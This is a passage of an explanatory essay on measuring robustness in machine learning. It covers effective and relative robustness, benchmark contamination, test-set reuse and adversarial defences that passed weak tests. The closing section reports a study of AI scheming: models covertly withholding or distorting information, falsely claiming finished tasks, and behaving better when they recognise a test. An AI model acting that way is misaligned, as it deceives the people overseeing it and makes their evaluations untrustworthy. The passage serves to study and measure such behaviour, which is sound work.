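Auditors also have to say whether "tolerance" means the size of a permitted change or a minimum level of performance. Freiesleben and Grote use it for the permitted change, whereas Ben Braiek and Khomh's phrase "below the permitted tolerance level" reads like a minimum. But Ben Braiek and Khomh also want a lower tolerance for a clinical model than for a spam filter, and a lower minimum would let the clinical model perform worse.

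### Effective and relative robustness

The drop is a poor basis for comparing training methods too, because it varies with ordinary accuracy even among models with no special protection. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) fits a line to the baseline models of Taori and colleagues, using each model's average accuracy over several shifts of ImageNet. The line is straight when both accuracies are expressed as log odds, logit(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)):

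$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = 0.76\,\operatorname{logit}(\text{ordinary accuracy}) - 1.49$$

By this formula, a model with an ordinary accuracy of 76% should score about 35% under shift, a drop of 41 points. A model with an ordinary accuracy of 30% should score about 11%, a drop of 19 points. The weaker model looks more than twice as stable because its accuracy was lower to begin with.

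Taori and colleagues therefore compare a model with what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Let acc₁(f) be the ordinary accuracy of model f and acc₂(f) its accuracy under the shift. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that standard models with ordinary accuracy x usually reach. The effective robustness of f is

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

The line β is fitted only to models trained on the usual ImageNet training set without a robustness strategy. A model on this line has zero effective robustness, whatever its accuracy.

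A strategy can increase effective robustness and still do harm, if it lowers both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure. If f′ is the model that results from applying a strategy to f, its relative robustness is

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose a strategy lowers ordinary accuracy from 76% to 70% and shifted accuracy from 35% to 33%. The line from *Interpreting CLIP* predicts 30% shifted accuracy for a model with 70% ordinary accuracy, so the new model's effective robustness is +3 points. But its relative robustness is −2 points, because its shifted accuracy is lower than the old model's. Developers who want correct answers under the shift are better off with the old model.

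The table shows each measure for the two models from the start of the section, assuming that standard models with an ordinary accuracy of 80% usually score 68% under the shift, and those with 90% usually score 79%.

| Measure | 80% model | 90% model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 5 points | 14 points | How much accuracy does the shift cost? |
| Accuracy under shift | 75% | 76% | How often is the model right under the shift? |
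| Effective robustness | +7 | −3 | Does the model do better than standard models with the same ordinary accuracy? |
| Relative robustness | −1, if developers made it from the 90% model | +1, if developers made it from the 80% model | Did the strategy raise accuracy under the shift? |

Neither effective nor relative robustness can replace the floor in an audit. Effective robustness depends on which other models the researchers used to fit β, so it can change while the audited model stays the same. It can also be high for an inaccurate model. One network that Taori and colleagues trained on blurred images classified only 31.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. Its effective robustness was 1.3 points on ImageNetV2, a later test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. That was higher than the 1.1 points of EfficientNet-L2, a highly accurate network trained on 300 million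 extra images.

### What 204 ImageNet models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 with a robustness strategy and 30 trained on much more data. The conditions included artificial corruptions, adversarial attacks and seven natural shifts, which used unmodified images. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so an ideal model should lose little accuracy between them.

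One of the natural shifts, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, consists of neighbouring video frames that look alike to a person. Ordinary accuracy is a model's accuracy on one frame from each set. Under shift, a model gets credit only if it is right on every similar frame nearby, up to 20 of them. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

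The 6.7 average covers all the adversarially robust models in the study, while the −8.5 covers only variants of ResNet-50, which the researchers could compare with the same unmodified original. These variants had an average effective robustness of 4.3, so they were steadier than standard networks with the same ordinary accuracy, but they were less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. On a second set of videos, YTBB-Robust, they averaged +3.9 and −0.7 on the same two measures. A researcher who reported only effective robustness would have recommended a strategy that, on average, made ResNet-50 less accurate on the worst frames of both sets.

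The two measures can also agree. On the paintings, cartoons and other renditions that Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points. Its relative robustness, calculated from their error rates, was 10.7. But on ImageNetV2 the same combination had an effective robustness of −0.08, so its benefit did not carry over to a different natural shift. One adversarially trained network with added denoising layers also did well on the renditions, with an effective robustness of 22.7 and a relative robustness of 5.7.

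Robustness to artificial changes poorly predicted robustness on ImageNetV2. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between the two was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better, but training on those corruptions did not produce it.

Training on larger and more diverse data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts. The gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained on 11,000 categories instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Size alone was not enough, because a network trained on 300 million extra images had an effective robustness of −0.23. When the researchers trained on random subsets of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. They caution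 that shrinking ImageNet may not show what happens when a dataset grows far beyond it.

### A requirement on strategies, reprinted as a requirement on models

Taori and colleagues conclude that a useful robustness intervention should have both positive effective and positive relative robustness. In their 2024 primer, Ben Braiek and Khomh summarise these measures but apply the requirement to a model instead of an intervention, writing that "a robust model should obtain both positive effective and relative robustness scores". In that form, the requirement is impossible to apply in many audits.

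Relative robustness compares two models, so it is undefined when either is missing. A hospital that buys a finished program may have no version of it without the strategy, and a standard model never had a strategy. An auditor following the primer could neither pass nor fail such models. Even when a counterpart exists, the choice of counterpart affects the score. A model that scores 76% under the shift has a relative robustness of +1 compared with a model that scores 75% and −4 compared with one that scores 80%, although its diagnoses are the same in both cases.

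Just before this, the primer correctly describes relative robustness as a measure of a strategy's effect. It also prints β as a number multiplied by ordinary accuracy, although β is a function of ordinary accuracy. A reader who follows the printed formula will get the wrong effective robustness.

### Changing the modelling choice instead of the data

For the two models compared, a modelling choice counts as an amelioration strategy in Freiesleben and Grote's sense exactly when its relative robustness is positive. Their definition doesn't require effective robustness. Suppose a new architecture raises ordinary accuracy from 76% to 80% and shifted accuracy from 35% to 39%, as the line from *Interpreting CLIP* predicts. Its relative robustness is +4 and its effective robustness is zero, so the architecture counts as an amelioration strategy but doesn't meet Taori and colleagues' requirement.

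The hospital's developers should still use it. Taori and colleagues agree that more accurate models are useful. Their stricter requirement is for researchers who want to know whether a strategy has an effect that a general gain in accuracy would not.

Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness fits amelioration strategies less well. When the modelling choice is the modifier, a "robust" result means the strategy is useless. A "not robust" result is little help either, because the distance in their formula has no sign. With a tolerance of 3 points, a strategy that adds 5 points and one that removes 5 are both "not robust", so developers can't use the result to choose between them.

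Freiesleben and Grote mention an experiment on saliency maps, images that highlight the pixels behind a model's prediction. The maps hardly changed when researchers altered the model, a bad sign, since they are supposed to explain how the model works. Freiesleben and Grote say that robustness must be "interpreted negatively" here. Developers can interpret stability under a change of strategy in the same way.

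Stability is good, however, when the choice is arbitrary. If accuracy stays the same across random seeds and ways of splitting the data, the developers' result doesn't depend on luck. Whether they should hope for stability therefore depends on why they varied the choice, which the definition leaves them to consider. When they apply a remedy, they want a change in the right direction. Unlike the measure in the definition, relative robustness has a sign that shows the direction of the change.

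### When ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Effective robustness is meaningful only if ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from random forests to large neural networks. They used R² to measure how closely a line fit the models' ordinary and shifted accuracies, with 1 meaning that every model lies exactly on the line. R² was 0.996 for ImageNetV2 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years than the training images. Changing the settings, the length of training or the number of training examples moved models along the line but not off it. On such shifts, developers can improve shifted accuracy by improving ordinary accuracy.

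The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data did not hold for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer. Models that were right on 95% of images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove this spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it considerably. The COVID-19 models of DeGrave and colleagues behaved similarly.

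The correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift can even be negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this.

Models trained on web-scale data lie well above the line, which raises a different problem. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, whereas CLIP has high effective robustness. It attributes this more to the distribution of CLIP's training data than to the amount. But researchers fitted the line to models trained on ImageNet, for which ImageNet pictures are familiar and sketches are not. Both may be familiar to a model trained on the web. Taori and colleagues had a similar worry about networks trained on Instagram pictures, which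 may have included renditions like those in the test.

It is surprising that the line is so common if models rely on shortcuts. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. If the model gets better at using the background, its ordinary accuracy rises but it makes more mistakes on cows that stand on sand, so the line should slope downwards.

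Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that popular benchmarks don't contain enough examples where the shortcut fails. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that these datasets don't test for harmful shortcuts. This may help explain why ordinary training did so well in DomainBed, since removing a shortcut gains little on a test where the shortcut still works. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for test data from events that disrupted the usual patterns, such as a pandemic.

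Models with higher ordinary accuracy can also do better on a whole test set but worse on part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a search algorithm to find such subsets, some of which contained more than half of the test set. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity. A search over many subsets will turn up some odd ones by chance, but a doctor can recognise these patient groups, and an auditor can set a minimum score for each and check that models meet it on new patients.

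In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best strategies on one benchmark for shortcuts could do poorly on another. They advise developers to choose a strategy by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

### Measuring stability without accuracy

Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues object to using accuracy at all to measure robustness in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025). They want a measure that never rises as the shift grows stronger, and that differs between models only because they respond differently to the shift. They argue that accuracy fails the second condition. A classifier that gives every image the same label doesn't respond to any shift, and neither does a perfect classifier, so both are robust even though their accuracies differ.

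This is a good objection to ranking models by their accuracy under shift, but a weaker one to measuring how much their accuracy drops. If the shifted test set contains altered versions of the same images, neither the constant classifier nor the perfect classifier loses any accuracy.

Their alternative, posterior agreement, compares a model's outputs on each image with its outputs on a shifted version of that image. It does not use the correct labels. For N images and K classes, let p_i(j) be the probability that the model gives to class j for image i, and q_i(j) the probability for the shifted version. Posterior agreement is then

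$$\mathrm{PA}=\max_{\gamma\ge 0}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\Big(K\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_i(j)\,q_i(j)\Big)$$

The inner sum is large when the model favours the same class both times. γ controls how sharply the model's raw scores are converted into the probabilities p and q. A high γ increases both the reward for matching predictions and the penalty for mismatches, and the formula uses the γ that gives the highest total. For a two-way classifier that is equally confident about every image, the result is 0.69 if every label stays the same, 0.49 if 95% do, 0.37 if 90% do and zero if half do.

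In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, Carvalho and colleagues change the robustness target from the model's performance to its predictions. A constant classifier deserves a perfect score on that target because its predictions never change. A hospital also needs correct predictions, so it can't replace a performance floor with posterior agreement.

Carvalho and colleagues compared posterior agreement with the attack failure rate, an accuracy-based score, on models with and without defences against adversarial attacks. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the attack failure rate overstated the robustness of an undefended model, especially when only a few images were attacked, while posterior agreement consistently showed that the model was vulnerable. On ImageNet, the two measures ranked the defences in the same order, though posterior agreement did so with fewer attacked images.

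In practice the measure didn't fully meet the second condition either. Without any shift, every model should have received the same perfect score, but the search for γ stopped early and more confident models scored higher. Carvalho and colleagues regard this difference as extra information about confidence, but it wasn't caused by a shift.

Posterior agreement needs no labels, which makes it attractive to an auditor who has no diagnoses for her new images. But it needs matched pairs, and a hospital rarely X-rays the same patient on two machines. It also can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the diagnosis. When a cough became a weaker sign of COVID-19, a model that used only symptoms would have made the same predictions as before, so its agreement would have been perfect even though it made more mistakes. Carvalho and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that only the inputs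 shift.

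## How training and testing on the same conditions misleads

The meaning of a test score depends on which conditions the model was trained on. Suppose developers are building a model that reads road signs on a foggy coast. They add simulated fog to some of the training photographs, and the model's error in fog falls from 40% to 15%. Training on fog was a sound strategy because they expect fog. If they measured the error on new photographs, the 15% is good evidence of how the model will perform in fog of that kind. But it is no evidence that the model can handle snow or a low sun, which the developers left out of training, because the model may have learned to handle only fog.

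Researchers call a test contaminated when the training data overlap with it. Whether the overlap does harm depends on the claim the test must support.

| Claim | Kind of claim | What the training data must not contain |
|---|---|---|
| "This model works in coastal fog" | Audit verdict | The test photographs |
| "Training on fog makes our models better in coastal fog" | Effect of a strategy | The test photographs |
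| "This model works in weather it has never met" | Audit verdict | The test photographs, or any weather like theirs |
| "Our training method prepares models for weather they have never met" | Effect of a strategy | The test photographs, or any weather like theirs |

If the training data contains the test photographs, the model can memorise the answers, and none of the four claims is reliable. If it contains the fog but not the photographs, the first two claims are unaffected, but the last two are no longer supported.

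### The rule against training on ImageNet-C

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of 15 artificial corruptions, to test how networks handle corruptions that are new to them. Networks often memorise the distortions they train on, so researchers who trained on these 15 would overestimate how robust their networks were. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage the practice and ask anyone who does it to say so clearly. They allow training with other distortions and supply four extra corruptions for tuning, including speckle noise and spattered mud.

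The rule excludes corruptions by name, but images altered in permitted ways can still look like the excluded corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on images overlaid with altered copies of themselves, without using motion blur. Networks trained with shifted copies still did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images, while networks trained with recoloured copies did not. Several overlaid shifted copies look like a blur, so the networks trained with them had in effect trained on the test corruption without breaking the rule.

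To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used a network that had trained with only the default augmentation. The last layer before its output turns each image x into a list of numbers, f̂(x). For any transformation t, they calculated how much it changes these numbers on average over 100 images:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Two transformations are similar if they shift the numbers in similar ways. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

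$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

where A is a large sample of transformations that the method produces and c runs over random versions of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues call this the minimal sample distance, because it counts only the closest transformation in the sample.

They chose the closest one instead of the average because a network needs very few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels), the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. A method that produces something like fog once in a hundred images can therefore prepare a network for fog, even though its average image looks nothing like fog.

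Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine basic transformations, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a scheme's distance from the corruption and the error on it was above 0.6, so closer schemes usually had lower error. Brightness was an exception.

If resemblance explains much of the gain on ImageNet-C, the gain should shrink on corruptions that look different. The researchers built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with default training would have about the same error rate on the new set as on the old one, and they settled on the selection procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results. The table gives error rates in per cent for the same type of network, and the gain is the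 reduction in error compared with default training.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

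Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image, and three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are kinds of noise. AugMix mixes many operations, so its training images have more chances to resemble an unforeseen corruption.

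The new set was not simply harder, since the error of five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, with no consistent direction. But the size of the remaining gains depends heavily on which corruptions are in the set. Without two of the ten corruptions, Patch Gaussian would have an error of 57.2%, against 57.4% for default training. One of those two, a noise of dark pixels, resembles the impulse noise in ImageNet-C, even though it counted as different under the distance measure.

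These results weaken the claim that a strategy prepares networks for unfamiliar corruptions. The 8.8 points that Patch Gaussian gained on ImageNet-C are still a fair estimate of its effect on the benchmark's 15 corruptions, and a developer who expects sensor noise has good reason to try it. An audit verdict that names the 15 corruptions is also still valid. *Suppress and Diversify* (August 2026), which is about refining parts of a network instead of augmenting data, still describes augmentation as a dominant approach that consistently improves corruption robustness. Readers of augmentation results therefore need to ask how closely the augmentations resemble the test corruptions.

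Mintun and colleagues suggest splitting the transformations into training, validation and test sets that look different from one another, as developers do with images. ImageNet-C has only 15 types of corruption, and some augmentation methods combine only about ten basic operations, so both are tiny datasets by machine learning standards and easy to overfit. The four extra corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich can't serve as a separate set because they look too much like the other 15.

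Resemblance might also explain why Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial corruptions rarely carried over to natural shifts, while Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found cases where augmentation helped. The two groups used different corruptions and different real images. Mintun and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that some of the corruptions looked more like the real images they were paired with than others did.

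### Models that have already seen the web

Keeping a condition out of training requires knowing what is in the training data. Researchers could be fairly sure that almost every image in ImageNet was an ordinary photograph, but nobody has looked through the hundreds of millions of captioned web images that developers use to train models like CLIP.

CLIP does far better than ImageNet models on sketches, paintings and other renditions, but this doesn't prove that it can generalize to unfamiliar styles, because its training data included images in those styles. An earlier study removed near-copies of the test images from a CLIP training set and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that this left other sketches and paintings in the training set, where renditions made up at least 6.4% of the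 images. They distinguish sample contamination, in which the training data contain the test images or near-copies of them, from domain contamination, in which the training data contain other images in the same style.

To remove the style as well, the researchers labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They used these labels to train programs to sort images by style, and kept only the images that the programs classified with very high confidence. About 200 million images yielded a set of 57 million natural images and a set of 16 million renditions. The researchers also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. Then they trained CLIP from scratch on several collections of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the cleaned tests.

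| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

CLIP trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as CLIP trained on a random sample. The ratio was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The researchers take this as a sign that it would also hold for larger sets, though they could not test that.

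These results are evidence against CLIP's ability to handle unfamiliar styles, but they also strongly support an amelioration strategy. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions improved performance on renditions by 23 points and reduced it on natural images by less than one point, so a developer who expects a model to encounter drawings should include them in its training data.

The same distinction applies to CLIP's high effective robustness. A model trained only on natural images matched the effective robustness of models trained on ordinary samples of LAION when tested on natural photographs under shift, but its effective robustness was much lower on renditions. The researchers did not remove from its training data the kinds of photograph that appear in the natural tests, so familiarity may also partly explain its result on those tests.

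Corruptions have the same problem as styles. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found blurred, noisy and foggy pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C therefore no longer shows that a web-trained model can handle corruptions absent from its training data. Their replacement, *LAION-C*, uses six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. Each distortion has five levels of intensity, and the test set contains more than 130,000 images in 16 broad categories.

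Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that these distortions are less familiar to web-trained models than those in ImageNet-C. They found images in LAION that look like ImageNet-C's, the 58 models they tested did worse on LAION-C, and by a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION while ImageNet-C is about 40. The models' lower scores are weak evidence, because the highest intensity was tuned until either people or one particular model could only guess, so LAION-C may be harder without being less familiar. The distance is better evidence, though some training images could still look like the test images.

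They also showed distorted images to 19 people in a laboratory. The best models did about as well as the best person on three of the distortions and much better on the other three. If the distortions were new to the models, recent progress can't all come from having seen the test conditions. This is consistent with the result on renditions, because a model can get better at unfamiliar distortions and still get most of its skill with sketches from the sketches it trained on.

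Li and colleagues trained one network on the six LAION-C distortions to test whether the distorted images still contained enough information to identify the objects. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on images with stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on images with vertical lines. They use these figures only to show that the task is possible, and they ask others not to train on the distortions. But LAION-C is public, so newer web training data may already include it.

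When a hospital audits the claim that a model works on device C, it doesn't matter whether the foundation model behind it was trained on images from such a device. The auditor only has to make sure that it wasn't trained on her test images, which she can do by collecting them after training has finished and keeping them off the web. But if the supplier claims that the model will work on any future device, she needs images from a device that is absent from the training data. If the supplier can't say what the training data contain, she should restrict the verdict to the devices she has tested.

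### Using the same test set again and again

A test set can lose its value even if no test image enters the training data. Suppose the X-ray model fails on device C, and the auditor tells the developers its score on 400 test images. The developers change the model and learn its new score on the same images. After fifty rounds, they have kept the changes that happened to suit those images and dropped the rest.

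The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping a test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Picking the best of several runs by their test scores inflates the reported score, and using those scores to design the next model can inflate it far more.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives the theory for k models and n test cases. If developers build all k models without looking at the test scores, the largest error in those scores is of the order of

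$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}}$$

If they combine models on the basis of their scores, the bias can reach the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

Suppose 100 models diagnose by tossing a coin, and each is tested on the same 400 images, half from ill patients and half from healthy ones. The best model will score about 56% by luck. A developer who sees all the scores can reverse the answers of every model that scored below 50% and then take a majority vote of all 100. Each model is now right slightly more often than not on these particular images, so the vote scores about 65% on them, but it is still right only half the time on new patients.

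Scientists reuse their own test sets and also share them with each other. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), each published model contains some information about the test set, which passes to later models. By 2019, researchers had been developing models on the same ImageNet images for almost a decade, so there was good reason to fear that much of the apparent progress wasn't real.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this with ImageNetV2, which they built for the purpose. They took 10,000 new images from the same photo website and a similar period as the originals, and hired annotators in the same way. Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points. They split the change in error into three parts, where S and S′ are the old and new test sets and D and D′ are the distributions behind them:

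$$L_S-L_{S'}=\underbrace{(L_S-L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}}+\underbrace{(L_D-L_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}}+\underbrace{(L_{D'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

Sampling error is at most about one percentage point with 10,000 images, so it can't explain the drop. The adaptivity gap is the loss in accuracy from reusing the test set, and the distribution gap is the effect of any differences between the old and new images.

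Recht and colleagues compared models from different years to tell these two explanations apart. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, so they should have lost the most accuracy if reuse were to blame, but they lost the least. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while one of the best models of 2018 fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Across the models, each point of accuracy gained on the old set corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

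In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy to how the new images were chosen. Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old by how many annotators agreed with each label, but they had asked only about ten annotators per image, so the figures were noisy. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to tossing fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as coins that always land heads, but they are still fair. Similarly, some of the new images had matched the old ones by luck. When 40 annotators looked at each image, they agreed with the label 85.2% of the time for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Overfitting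 from reuse might account for some of that remainder, but so might other differences between the sets.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* cites a study of about a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one test set and the organisers rank them on another. The study also found little evidence of substantial overfitting, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as "deeply surprised" by such results. One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, is that models in a field make many of the same mistakes, so testing a hundred of them gives far less opportunity for lucky fits than testing a hundred that guess independently at random.

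This evidence is more reassuring about strategies than about audits. The improvements that researchers had measured on the old ImageNet images carried over in full to the new ones, but the accuracy levels did not. The model ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the old set and 67.0% on the new one. It would have passed an audit requiring 75% accuracy on the old set, then failed on new images from nominally the same source. Reuse of the old test set was probably not the main cause of the drop, but the audit's verdict would still have been wrong.

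An auditor also shouldn't assume that her own test set would stay as reliable when reused as ImageNet did. ImageNet has 1,000 categories while her 400 X-rays have two, and *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical results that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many categories. The same study measured how often tuning on validation data led developers to settings that did worse on new data than settings they had already found. In about 60% of tuning runs this did not happen, but for some flexible types of model the loss was substantial when developers relied on a single held-out set.

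The simplest fix is to test the final model on fresh images and tell the developers only whether it passed. When fresh data are too expensive, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a reusable holdout, a program that holds the test data and answers the developers' queries. If the training and test results roughly agree, the program returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the test data. Otherwise it returns the test result with random noise added. Cross-validation is no substitute, because it uses the same data to choose a model and to validate it.

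### Defences that passed weak tests

Adversarial tests have the same problem. A developer who invents a defence for an image classifier usually improves it until it stops the attacks she knows about, then reports that result. But she claims that no small change to an image will make the model misclassify it, including changes her attacks would never find.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote in 2019 that new attacks often quickly defeated new defences, with a few exceptions on small images, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown one reason the year before, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. An automated search for harmful changes uses a signal from the model to judge whether it is getting closer to an error. Some defences scrambled this signal, so the search failed even though the errors were still there. Athalye,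 Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven depended on this effect. With tests suited to each defence, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

In these cases the audit verdict is wrong because the model only seemed safe. The strategy's measured effect is also too large, at least for attacks, because the models had become harder to test without becoming much harder to fool. A defence that fails against attacks can still help under other conditions. Researchers bypassed a defence called adversarial logit pairing soon after its publication, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a network trained with it changed its predictions about 41% less often across sequences of slightly altered images. The alterations included noise, blur and tilting, and no attacker had chosen them.

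*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) recommends that the people who test a defence know how it works and seriously try to defeat it. It also lists signs that the test itself is broken. For example, a search that is allowed to change an image without limit should always succeed, so if it doesn't, the search is at fault.

Standard evaluation now starts with a fixed set of different attacks that needs no tuning by the developer. The best known is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and all but one had lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than 10 points. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, uses it as the standard test. Because developers can also fit a defence to a fixed set of attacks, a careful evaluation adds tests designed for the particular defence. Without a certificate,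 even these tests give only an upper limit on the model's accuracy under attack.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an X-ray classifier, some language models can tell an audit from ordinary use, and may behave differently when they do. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study in which this made it hard to measure the effect of an amelioration strategy. OpenAI ran the study with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

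Scheming means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. The researchers measured what they call covert actions, which are easier to observe. A model acts covertly when it deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to a task. Their strategy was to train two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of written principles against deception and reason about them before acting. They knew that testing on the training conditions could mislead, so other researchers built the tests independently, with different methods and for different uses. The tests comprised 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments.

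The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction. OpenAI then used an internal test of conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, in which a model might, for example, falsely claim to have finished a task. On this test, the training reduced deception by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the figures aren't directly comparable because the two kinds of test measure different things, and it does not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller.

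One possible reason is that the models had become better at noticing that they were in a test. The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to find out whether noticing a test changes behavior. Covert actions increased when they removed remarks about being in a test and decreased when they inserted such remarks. The training against scheming also made the models more likely to notice tests, as did ordinary training to improve their abilities.

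An invented example shows how this can produce an apparent gain. Suppose a model acts covertly in 15% of cases when it thinks the situation is real and in 1% when it recognises a test. It recognises 20% of tests before training and 80% afterwards. Its measured rate of covert actions falls from about 12% to about 4%, but its rate in real use stays at 15%.

The new environments in the study differed from the training environments in almost every respect, but they were all still tests. Keeping fog out of the training data makes a fog test informative about unfamiliar weather. The study had no comparable option, because a model that has learned to behave well in tests will also behave well in any new test it recognises as one.

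Evaluation awareness therefore weakens both claims. A low rate of covert actions in a test is weak evidence of how the model behaves in use, and the difference between the trained and untrained models combines a change in behaviour with a change in how often they notice the test. Covert actions also fell in realistic conversations, which suggests that some of the improvement was real, though the models may have recognised some of those conversations as tests too.

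The most direct fix is to make tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or to measure its behaviour in real use. To estimate the strategy's effect, researchers can also compare the trained and untrained models only on cases where neither shows signs of recognising a test. That comparison and the experiments with edited reasoning both assume that the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour. OpenAI therefore urges developers to keep their models' reasoning readable until there are better ways to study scheming.

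## What follows a failed audit

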